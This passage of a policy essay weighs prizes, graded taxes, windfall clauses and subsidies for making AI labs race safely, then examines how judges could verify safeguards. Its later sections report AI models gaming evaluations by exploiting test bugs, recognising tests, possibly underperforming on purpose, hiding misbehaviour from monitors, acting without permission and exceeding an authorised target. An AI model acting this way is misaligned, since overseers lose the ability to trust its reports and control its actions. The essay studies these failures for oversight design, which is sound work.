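Congress would therefore have to provide the whole $80 billion before any lab had earned it. This makes a prize less politically appealing, since legislators can't announce the sum now and leave a later Congress to pay it. The rule also makes it difficult to offer a prize that grows with the value of the AI industry, because an agency can raise the amount only once it has the extra money.

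Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, but prize money stays available until the agency spends it. NASA's prize law also forbids moving the money to another use for ten fiscal years. That would be a good rule for AI prizes too, though it binds only the agency, so Congress could still take the money back by passing another law.

Ten years also includes at least two presidential elections. A new administration couldn't simply ignore the published criteria, but it could appoint an agency head who chose different judges, and people can easily disagree about what "adequate safeguards" means. The commissioners who doubted Harrison's watch delayed his money without abolishing the longitude prize. Prize laws can also expire. An Energy Department programme that included hydrogen prizes lost its power to announce competitions on September 30, 2018, under the U.S. Code's *Prizes for achievement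 in grand challenges of science and technology*.

The government could make its promise more credible by giving the money to independent trustees at the start, under a contract that specifies when they must pay it out and when they must return it. A lab denied the prize could then sue the trustees instead of lobbying Congress. The contract would need precise criteria, because correcting a bad test would be as hard as canceling the prize.

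A government also has to convince labs that it will refuse to pay for bad safeguards, which may be harder than convincing them that it will pay for good ones. The lab claiming the prize would be one of the country's most valuable companies, and with $80 billion at stake, it would have a strong incentive to dispute a rejection by the judges.

The law also lets a company win cash only if it is incorporated in the United States and has its main place of business there. A foreign lab in the same race would therefore have no cash prize to lose by skipping its safeguards.

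### Paying the richest companies

An $80 billion prize for Anthropic would in effect belong to its shareholders. Going by the stakes that Mint and The Paypers report, about $12 billion of it would go to Amazon, $10 billion to Google and $8 billion to the seven founders, ignoring tax. Most taxpayers are much poorer than these shareholders, and they might reasonably ask why they should pay a company not to endanger them, when governments don't usually pay factories not to poison rivers.

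The best reply is that the prize could still be worth the money. An $80 billion prize that lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth paying if the catastrophe would cost more than $8 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. But this holds only if no cheaper method would reduce the risk as much. In Gan's model, a rule that slows every lab equally reduces the risk by much more and doesn't require a prize. The case for paying is strongest if governments can't pass or enforce such a rule.

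The government could also make the prize depend on the winner letting other labs use its safeguards. It can't take any rights to an entrant's inventions without written consent, but it can negotiate a licence. This condition would be fairer to taxpayers and might make the whole industry safer, though a lab would demand more money if the safeguards also made its products better.

AI companies could also fund the prize themselves. The general prize law allows private contributions as long as donors get no special treatment. With three labs, each would pay about $27 billion towards an $80 billion prize. If they had to pay regardless of how they acted, they would have the same incentive to be careful as with public money. They seem unlikely to volunteer, especially OpenAI, which is losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

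### Adding to the winner's power

The winner would already have the most powerful AI in the world, and the government would then give it enough money to pay for nine months of Anthropic's largest computing contracts. A few people might control how the company used the money. At Anthropic, a majority of the seven co-founders directs a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on key corporate matters, according to CNA. Anthropic says concentrated control helps reduce the risks from AI. That may be true, but it depends heavily on the founders being wise.

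A defender of the prize can argue that most of this power would come from the AI, not the prize money. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from investors in November without passing any public test of its safeguards. If one company is going to become this powerful, it is better that the company has passed such a test.

This reply is fairly convincing for a prize of a few billion dollars, but less so for one large enough to change how a lab behaves. The government could pay in yearly instalments and stop if the company misused its system, which would give the public some influence after the race. But a company with transformative AI may soon not need the money.

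To limit the company's power, the government could also require it to pass the prize on to its shareholders and staff, so that it couldn't spend the money on more computers. The owners would still have a reason to want safeguards. But the prize would be less fair, because public money would go directly to some of the richest people in the world.

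## Second prizes, graded taxes and payments for safe conduct

The rewards for winning already drive the race between AI labs, and a prize for the first lab would add to them. Other payment rules are meant to make it matter less who wins, or to pay labs for careful work before anyone has won. The evidence for these rules comes from formal models, in which some of them have the opposite of the intended effect.

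### A second prize for a lesser system

The economists who suggested second prizes for AI races based the idea on a model of a contest. Every team pays for its own research, and at most one of them builds the dominant AI system. If a team does x units of research and its rival does x′, the team's chance of building that system is:

a·x/(b + x + x′)

Here a is the team's best possible chance with its present knowledge, and b measures how hard the problem is, since even a team without a rival can fail. Each unit of research costs c, and the dominant system is worth 1. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning without expecting to lose money.

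A team without a rival therefore keeps adding research until its expected winnings just cover its costs. This happens when x equals a/c − b, which the economists call the competition coefficient, or ρ (rho). If a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.1, then ρ is 3, so the team spends 0.3 on three units of research and has a 30 percent chance of building the dominant system.

Only the team with the highest coefficient takes part. A rival that pays 0.125 for each unit has a coefficient of 2.2, and once the leader is doing three units, any amount the rival spent would exceed what it could expect to win. The economists infer that the field will never be very large and guess that about half a dozen teams could seriously compete. That guess has held up well, but the model itself predicts a single competitor unless several teams tie for the highest coefficient, and no AI lab has deterred all the others.

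Suppose the sponsor adds a second prize worth α (alpha) for a system that is advanced but not dominant. If d is the team's best possible chance of building only the lesser system, the team's coefficient becomes (a + αd)/c − b. With α and d both at 0.5, the coefficient rises from 3 to 5.5. The team then has a 42 percent chance of building only the lesser system, which is presumably what the sponsor wanted, but its chance of building the dominant system also rises, from 30 to 34 percent.

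This happens because the same research leads to both systems. With a second prize, the team loses less if it falls short, so it can justify trying harder.

This result weakens the economists' case for a second prize as a way to reduce the danger from AGI. They argue that the prize would make teams invest more and might keep out teams that couldn't afford to. But they also say that it makes the dominant system more likely and public control of AI more urgent. Extra investment would reduce the danger if it went into safety, but teams in this model can't invest in safety. The prize also doesn't keep any teams out in the example, because only the leader was taking part before it was added.

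The harm is fairly small. Even a second prize almost as valuable as the first would raise the chance of the dominant system to just under 36 percent, because the team can never do better than 40 percent. A team that wanted profit more than victory would do only one unit of research, and the second prize of 0.5 would raise its chance from 20 to 24 percent.

A second prize could reduce the danger if it attracted a different kind of team. Suppose a rival has at best a 0.2 chance of building the dominant system but a 0.8 chance of building the lesser one. Without a second prize, it stays out. With a second prize of 0.8, its coefficient is 7.4 against the leader's 7, so it replaces the leader in the contest and the chance of a dominant system falls from 30 to 18 percent. In reality the leader would probably carry on, since it has investors and customers. Still, a sponsor would do better to pay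 for work that leads away from the dominant system, such as a model that is good at medicine and very little else.

In Armstrong's model, paying teams simply for losing lowers the risk of disaster. The teams can't buy more capability, so the money can't speed anyone up. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and no information about capabilities, the risk is 20 percent. If a government promised each loser an extra tenth of the winner's reward, provided there was no disaster, the risk would fall to zero. If everyone's capability were public, the same promise would cut the risk only from 45 to 39 percent.

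Real labs could use the promise of a consolation payment to raise money for research, which would bring back the problem in the contest model. To avoid this, the payment shouldn't increase with a lab's progress. But such a payment would also appeal to companies that aren't really trying.

The economists propose that governments pay the second prize through public procurement. A government might order a system with little autonomy, or one that can't have goals of its own. This is the best part of the proposal, because the government can pay for particular limits on the system. But the lab would keep what it learned and might use it to build a system without those limits.

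### A tax that falls as safety rises

The same economists propose a tax on the team that builds the dominant system. The government would score the system from 0 to 1 on friendliness, meaning how well it serves people's interests. The team would pay a tax of up to 100 percent for the least friendly system and little or no tax for the friendliest.

In the example above, a 50 percent tax lowers the coefficient from 3 to 1 and the chance of a dominant system from 30 to 20 percent. A 75 percent tax makes the team give up.

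A tax therefore has the opposite effect on research to a second prize. A 50 percent tax has the same effect as a second prize of minus 0.4. Yet the economists recommend both. If a government taxed the dominant system at 50 percent and also offered an untaxed second prize of 0.5, the coefficient would be 3.5 and the chance of a dominant system would be 31 percent, slightly higher than if the government had done nothing.

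The tax on its own is a much better idea. The team in the model can't choose its friendliness score, so the tax only discourages research, but a real lab could try to improve its score. Suppose the tax rate is one minus the score, and a lab can raise its score from 0.5 to 0.8 by doing slower and more expensive research. Its tax would fall from 50 to 20 percent, so its research costs could rise by up to 60 percent without reducing its chance of winning. The lab would also gain from every improvement, whereas the Dole race gave a crew nothing for exceeding the minimum.

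A tax can also have the same effect as a very large prize. In the example of three labs competing for a $400 billion market, a 17 percent tax that applied only to a careless winner would be as effective as the $80 billion prize, and a 33 percent tax as effective as the $200 billion one. The government wouldn't have to pay the richest companies in the world, and the amount of the tax would adjust automatically to the size of the market.

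The weak point is timing, because the government would have to collect the tax after a lab had built the system but before the system did serious harm, and no tax could make up for a catastrophe. The winner might also be powerful enough to avoid paying. The economists acknowledge that companies already escape taxes by moving profits abroad, and that governments would eventually need to coordinate. They think coordination is less urgent while only a few countries do most of the advanced research.

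The tax also depends on an accurate friendliness score. Friendliness is as hard for a tax inspector to measure as for a prize judge, and a lab that could fool one could probably fool the other.

### Giving the winnings away

AI companies would in effect tax themselves by signing a windfall clause, a pledge to give away much of any enormous profits they make. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Signing costs little because such profits still seem unlikely to most companies at that point.

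Bova and colleagues find that a clause's effect on safety depends on the share a company pledges and how much it values the money it gives away. Suppose two companies have an enmity of 0.5, and one has a small lead of 0.1. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. Now suppose both have pledged 80 percent of the winnings, and each values a donated dollar at 70 cents.

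Losing is now only slightly worse than winning, because most of the money goes to the same causes either way. The leader raises its safety level to 0.76, and its expected value from the race rises from 0.20 to 0.58, although it will give most of its winnings away. If both pledged about 85 percent, the leader would choose complete safety and its expected value would be 0.74.

Companies are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous. In the main example of Bova and colleagues, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would both gain from pledging all their winnings if a donated dollar were worth at least 60 cents to them. With five companies and an enmity of 1, about 7 cents would be enough. Almost no company can expect to gain from a race that dangerous, so each has little to lose by giving up its winnings.

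Once the companies know who is ahead, the leader can gain from a suitable pledge whenever it values a donated dollar at 50 cents or more. But a leader so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway has no reason to join.

Whether 50 or 60 cents is realistic depends on whose money it is. A founder who is already a billionaire might value a dollar for malaria nets almost as much as a dollar of his own, but a pension fund with shares in the company probably wouldn't. As ordinary investors come to own more of the AI industry, a voluntary pledge becomes harder for companies to defend to their shareholders.

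Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. This protects a company from giving its winnings away while its rivals keep theirs, but it lets one reluctant lab block the whole scheme. The scheme also depends on the winner keeping its word when it may be strong enough to disrupt a lawsuit.

A pledge could also slow the race, if it held. In Gan's baseline, donating half of the winner's prize would lower the hurdle from 8.3 to about 5.8 percent a month. A shared public reward of 3B would lower it by the same amount, but the public would pay that money, whereas it would receive the donation.

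### Rewards and punishments during the race

Taxes and pledges take effect only after somebody has won the race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens if developers can reward or punish each other during the race.

In the model, pairs of developers compete in a race that lasts 100 rounds on average. Each developer works safely or unsafely in each round. Safe work costs 1 and moves at a speed of 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves faster, for example at 1.5. The two developers share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish also wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that wins by always working unsafely faces some risk of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings.

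The developers don't calculate the best strategy. They belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever earns more, with an occasional random experiment, so the model shows which habits spread. At a speed of 1.5, this depends on the disaster risk:

| Disaster risk | Better for developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
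| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so cutting corners benefits them as a group if they have more than a two-thirds chance of keeping their winnings, meaning a risk of loss below about 33 percent. Unsafe work still spreads at higher risks because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize.

The middle column accounts only for the developers. In this model, the careless winner loses its earnings in a disaster, but nobody else is harmed. Han and colleagues therefore treat unsafe work at a risk of, say, 30 percent as desirable innovation and warn that suppressing it would be over-regulation. That is hard to accept for a technology that might kill bystanders. The model is more useful for showing how to stop unsafe work from spreading, whatever level of risk the public will accept.

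Han and colleagues add two strategies. A punisher works safely and slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder also works safely and speeds up a rival that was safe, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Both give up some of their own speed to do this.

Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. If the two amounts are equal, rewarders can't displace unsafe developers unless the disaster risk is above 78 percent, and at that level of risk safe work would have spread without rewards. If a rewarder gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to its rival's, the threshold falls to 44 percent.

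Even then, rewarders stay rare. A developer that works safely and rewards nobody gets the same help for free, so it does better. The population tends to move from unsafe work to rewarding, then to plain safe work, and back to unsafe work. Rewards can shorten the unsafe part of this cycle, but they don't end it.

Punishment usually works at least as well as rewards when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. A punisher that completely stops an unsafe rival can make safe work prevail throughout that range, even if it also stops itself. Rewards do better when they take a lot from the giver but are highly effective, as in a test with a risk of 75 percent and the same figures of 1.5 and 3. If the population includes both punishers and rewarders, the punishers do better because they accept rewards without giving any.

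Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, because strong punishment might suppress work that was worth the risk. They prefer punishment when the risk is clearly high. How this advice applies to AI depends on who judges how much harm a mistake would do.

These rewards come from rivals rather than a treasury. Future of Life Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023) describes a recommended grant of $224,747 for Han to compare incentives from peers with those from institutions.

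A government that wanted to copy the idea would have to affect who finishes first, because the final prize is so much larger than the income earned during the race that small sums hardly matter. Han and colleagues find that their results hold even if unsafe developers sometimes get caught and lose a whole round's earnings. A modest annual bonus for good behaviour would probably have just as little effect.

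Giving safe labs extra computing power would be more effective. In the example, a boost of 0.5 would let a safe lab keep up with an unsafe one, removing the main advantage of cutting corners. But this model assumes that safe work is perfectly safe at any speed, so speeding it up does no harm. In Gan's model, much of the danger comes from reaching powerful AI before the safety research is ready, so speeding up a careful lab could make matters worse. If the labs would have been careful anyway, the government would be paying only to make them faster.

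### Cheaper computing for careful labs

Computing subsidies can backfire even without this problem. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy computing power and divide it between improving their AI's performance and making it safer. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms every firm.

The most important factor is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, which the model expresses as θ (theta). When the firms are identical, raising the price of computing power for all of them makes the outcome safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if θ is smaller. Here α is how quickly safety improves with more computing power, and β is how quickly performance does.

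Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 1.5 and a firm doubles its computing power for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 percent, because the improvement in safety work doesn't fully offset the added difficulty of controlling the system. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent. A general subsidy would therefore be harmful in the first case and helpful in the second.

Nobody knows the value of θ for transformative AI. Jensen and colleagues mention an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew, which suggests that safety might keep up with capability. But getting a chatbot to give harmless answers is probably much easier than controlling an AI that does its own research.

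A small subsidy to one firm can make the outcome less safe, for the same reason as a general subsidy. A very large one makes the outcome almost perfectly safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the firm only wants to win. If it also wants better AI for its own sake, it may keep prioritising capability over safety after its rivals have dropped out. The government would also be choosing which firm gets transformative AI, a choice that a prize would let it avoid.

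Subsidizing the most careful lab can be a mistake. Jensen and colleagues compare firms that disagree about how hard safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one firm thinks safety is trivial, the government should support its more worried competitor. But if the firms disagree only slightly, supporting the more worried one often makes the outcome less safe.

They also compare firms that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Subsidising the less careful firm is often better, because a careless firm that falls behind cuts safety sharply to catch up, more than a careful firm would. Giving the careless firm a comfortable lead removes its reason to do this. Such a subsidy would be hard to explain to voters.

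Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them. Their subsidies also pay for computing power regardless of how the firm uses it. They leave for future work contracts that give a firm cheaper computing only if it commits to a level of safety, which is the version a government would most want.

### Paying for safety one step at a time

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) proposes payments that do depend on results. The European Union would publish a series of safety milestones, such as a certain level of factual accuracy when a user asks for it. The first developer to reach a milestone would receive a fixed sum, and all developers could then compete for the next one.

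Each milestone is still a small race with one winner, but developers compete to make a model safer, and those that lose can soon try again. Rehse and colleagues would also require competitive performance, to rule out models that are safe only because they do very little. This is sensible, but if the EU kept raising the requirement to match the latest models, it would again be paying for capability.

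They also suggest a way to find out how large each payment must be. The EU would ask a random sample of registered developers what is the smallest reward that would make them compete, and how much they would pay for advanced computer chips. It would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would probably be offered the price named by a firm with bigger plans and a greater need for chips, and would find it too expensive.

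This might work with a hundred developers, but with five or six frontier labs, each could guess whose answer would set its price. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might also collude to raise the rewards. It would also be a little odd for a safety programme to sell scarce chips to labs in a race.

### Paying labs to change direction

Fist and colleagues want incentives for labs to move resources out of the riskiest research once they cross a threshold. A longer 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, gives examples of possible thresholds. An AI might find an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or design and make an effective biological weapon cheaply. A misaligned AI might cause a certain amount of harm. A threshold could also be a rate of improvement, whatever the AI was improving at.

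Before any of this happened, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would prepare guidelines on how to move researchers and computing power and how to keep the companies commercially viable in the meantime. One incentive the institute suggests is for the centre to sign contracts with labs to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams.

Such a payment might not have to be very large. Anthropic says it has less computing power than its customers want, so any it moved from research to serving them would earn money immediately. The main cost to a lab would be falling behind. In the $400 billion example, stopping for a month while two equal rivals continued would cost a lab about $6.6 billion.

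If all three stopped together, none would fall behind. Each would only wait another month for its money, which would cost it about $330 million at Gan's discount rate. The government could therefore pay all three to stop for about $1 billion, much less than compensating one lab for stopping alone. It should make each payment depend on all the labs stopping, although the last lab to agree could then hold out for more.

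Labs outside the scheme would be a smaller problem if they were well behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow American work so closely. On this view, American labs would lose some of their lead if they slowed down, but probably not all of it.

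A rival inside the scheme might still break the agreement. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A contract with that exception would fail once a rival released such a system, which is when the government would need the contract most.

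The government would also have to know what the labs were doing with their computers. The Institute for Progress explains that training a model and running a finished one use electricity in different patterns, so the government might be able to tell from a power meter that a lab had taken the money and continued training. A lab could try to disguise the pattern. It would be much harder to tell whether a training run was meant to make a model safer, and the institute thinks this may be impossible.

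A lab might also collect money for safety work it was going to do anyway. If the payments were generous, it might even hurry towards a threshold to be paid for stopping.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What the payment depends on | Speed | Safety | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second prize | Building a lesser system | Faster if the same research leads to the dominant system | No direct effect | Whether the system really is less powerful |
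| Graded tax | The winner's safety score | Slower | Better if the score is accurate | The score and the winner's profits |
| Windfall clause | The winner's profits | Slower in Gan's model | Better if every lab signs | The winner's profits |
| Speed boost for safe labs | Working safely | Faster for safe labs | Better if the boost is large enough | How each lab is working |
| Computing subsidy | Buying computing power | Usually faster for the labs that get it | Better or worse, depending on θ and who gets it | Which lab would use it best |
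| Safety milestones | Reaching a safety level first | Little change if required performance stays fixed | Better on whatever the tests cover | Safety and performance |
| Payment to change direction | Leaving risky research | Slower | Better if the lab really changes its work | Thresholds and computer use |

The graded tax has the best combination of effects, because it slows the labs, rewards each improvement in safety and raises money. But the government would have to collect that money from a company that may by then be more powerful than it is. Payments for safe conduct avoid this problem by changing what labs do before anyone wins, though inspectors would have to watch the labs much more closely.

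A government could fix part of the tax's timing problem by collecting it early. Each lab might hand some of its shares to independent trustees now and get them back later according to its safety score. The winner could not avoid paying, because the trustees would already hold the shares. The shares would be worthless after a catastrophe, so the plan would still do little to deter a lab that didn't believe a catastrophe could happen. The labs' shareholders would also oppose the plan, since the shares would come from them.

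## Judging whether safeguards have been demonstrated

The trustees in that plan couldn't return shares until someone had scored each lab's safety. Prize judges would need a similar score and would have to produce it while the company waited for its money.

### What the rules would have to settle

"Adequate safeguards" isn't a rule that anyone can apply. Before the first lab entered, the sponsor would have to settle at least the following:

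| Part of the rule | What it has to specify | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system must do, with which software and how much computing power | A lab qualifies using a special setup that it never tested for safety |
| Safeguards | Which harms they must prevent, and whether the threat is a user or the model itself | They stop criminals from misusing the model but can't stop the model |
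| Tests | Who writes them, who runs them and how many attempts a lab gets | The lab prepares for the test instead of the danger |
| Judges | Who pays them, what they may see and what they may publish | They see only what the lab shows them |
| Appeal | What a rejected lab may dispute, and by when | The lab releases the model while the lawyers argue |

Even capability, which looks easier to judge than safeguards, is hard to measure in a way that a prize sponsor could rely on. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the November statement that proposed a ceiling on superintelligence, OpenAI favours basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. But its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's Greek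 report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The values OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and a sponsor could hardly pay out billions based on a number that only the entrant can calculate.

The safeguards are harder to specify. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) went line by line through a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. She found that several of its main provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which the framework never defines. She also points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. OpenAI accepts that interpreting any shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", and a company that lost a prize would probably object to who made that judgment.

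### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test gives a model a task and records what it does. It can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a harmless result is weaker evidence that it can't. The model might have done worse things with different instructions or better software, or it might have underperformed on purpose.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September, got two very different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 percent with another. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense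 long conversations.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol had used the standard harness.

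Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The lower one is better for comparing companies, and the higher one better shows what Astra can do with its maker's tools. But if a prize had required 90 percent, the choice of harness would have decided whether OpenAI got the money. In July, OpenAI had already disputed the standard conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, which suits a leaderboard but wouldn't determine whether a company had won a prize. The sponsor should hear such objections and then commit to one harness before the contest starts.

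A lab would prefer a powerful harness for the capability test and a weak one for the danger test. The sponsor should require the same harness for both, because the safeguards have to work on the system that wins the prize.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had more trouble with Sol. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same kind of harness, for example by exploiting bugs in the tests. Its time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating, as METR (2026) explains:

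| How METR counts an attempt that cheats | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on test scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That judgment was sensible but would be an awkward basis for awarding or refusing $80 billion.

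Counting cheating as failure in a test of danger makes a model look safer than it is, because a model that breaks the rules to reach its goal is more worrying than one that can't reach it. That scoring is fair only in a contest of ability.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and that they set limits beyond which work can't proceed, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is working inside OpenAI to find out whether a model could work against its developers without anyone noticing.

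A clean result can therefore be bad news. METR found Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect. It was fairly open, and OpenAI had caught and reported it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably catch something worse too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A prize judge would have to work out whether a model with a clean record had behaved well or had hidden its misbehaviour.

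### Marking one's own work

OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model. On a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. This may well be a real improvement, but OpenAI also ran the test itself and announced the result in its launch material.

OpenAI also rates how dangerous its models' capabilities are. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, "High" and "Critical", each with its own safeguard requirements. OpenAI was still developing ways to evaluate some of the things a prize judge would most want to know when it published the framework, including whether a model deliberately underperforms or undermines its safeguards.

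Less than a month after launching Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz relays the company's explanation that the new model was more deceptive and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is good evidence that a company's own tests can lead it to cancel a release, but weaker evidence about what the same people would decide if a huge prize depended on the model passing.

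### A period of safe operation

Using a model for a while can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when employees used a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. A sponsor could require a similar trial, just as the amateur scheme would require three months of trouble-free use.

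Three months is too short to rule out rare disasters. A model that would cause a serious incident about once a year, at random, has a 78 percent chance of getting through three months without one. At one incident every ten years, the chance is 98 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a hundred years, the judges would need about 300 years without an incident.

Running many copies at once would build up experience faster, but only about failures that occur independently in each copy. It would provide little evidence about a flaw that all copies share and that appears only when circumstances change. A trial limited to employees would be safer for the public, but it would cover fewer situations. And in a race, a rival could use the three months to catch up.

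### Outside audit

Auditors inside a company can examine things that outsiders can't, such as what training rewarded and whether the company's monitors would notice misbehaviour. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

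The auditors' access is more limited than it sounds. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't, however, remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz thinks the auditors are well chosen, but complains that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He adds that their access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

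METR worked under similar limits when it tested Sol. OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A prize would need auditors who could tell the sponsor everything, even if the public saw less. A sponsor might get this by making access a condition of entry, since a lab that refused would give up its claim to the money.

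An audit can also check the wrong thing. Under OpenAI's June proposal, an auditor would check each year whether a lab had followed the safety requirements, including its own published framework. Khan objects that such an audit wouldn't establish whether the lab's public reports were complete, and that it tests the lab against rules it wrote itself. A lab with undemanding rules could pass easily.

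### Safety cases

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the term to deploying a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. This matters for a prize because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

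The four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI show how such an argument fits together. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

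The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because a clean record is weak evidence if nobody would have noticed an attempt. A judge should therefore spend most of the time on detection. The main advantage of a safety case is that it shows this dependence, which a single score would not.

But a safety case can't make up for missing evidence. When Anthropic sketched some safety cases in 2024, it thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible and that the ideal would be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages. Judges would have to find any weak step in an argument written by people who knew the system much better than they did.

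On September 28 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company thinks labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match when each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

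OpenAI's training safety guidelines include some good ideas for a prize jury. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, from the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn, a member of another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A sponsor could go further by hiring a rival lab's safety researchers to write the dissent, though OpenAI might be reluctant to show them its methods.

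The Indian Express points out that these rules cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends safety reviews to every stage from training to public release. The reviewers are still the company's own staff, an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. Mowshowitz considers the September list a big improvement on current practice but doubts that completing it would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. If he is right, a sponsor that demanded a real safety case today would either never pay the prize or pay it for something less.

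### How an unsafe system could win

If 30 of 100 entries are unsafe and the judges' test fails 80 percent of them, 6 unsafe entries pass. If the test also passes 90 percent of the 70 safe entries, or 63, then 6 of the 69 entries that pass are unsafe, about 9 percent.

This example assumes a more accurate test than anyone has for transformative AI. Even with that test, the government would have a 9 percent chance of giving an official safety award to an unsafe system.

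If each lab may try again after failing, and chance decides each attempt separately, the test soon becomes much less useful:

| Attempts allowed | Chance that an unsafe entry passes | Chance that a safe entry passes | Share of passing entries that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 9% |
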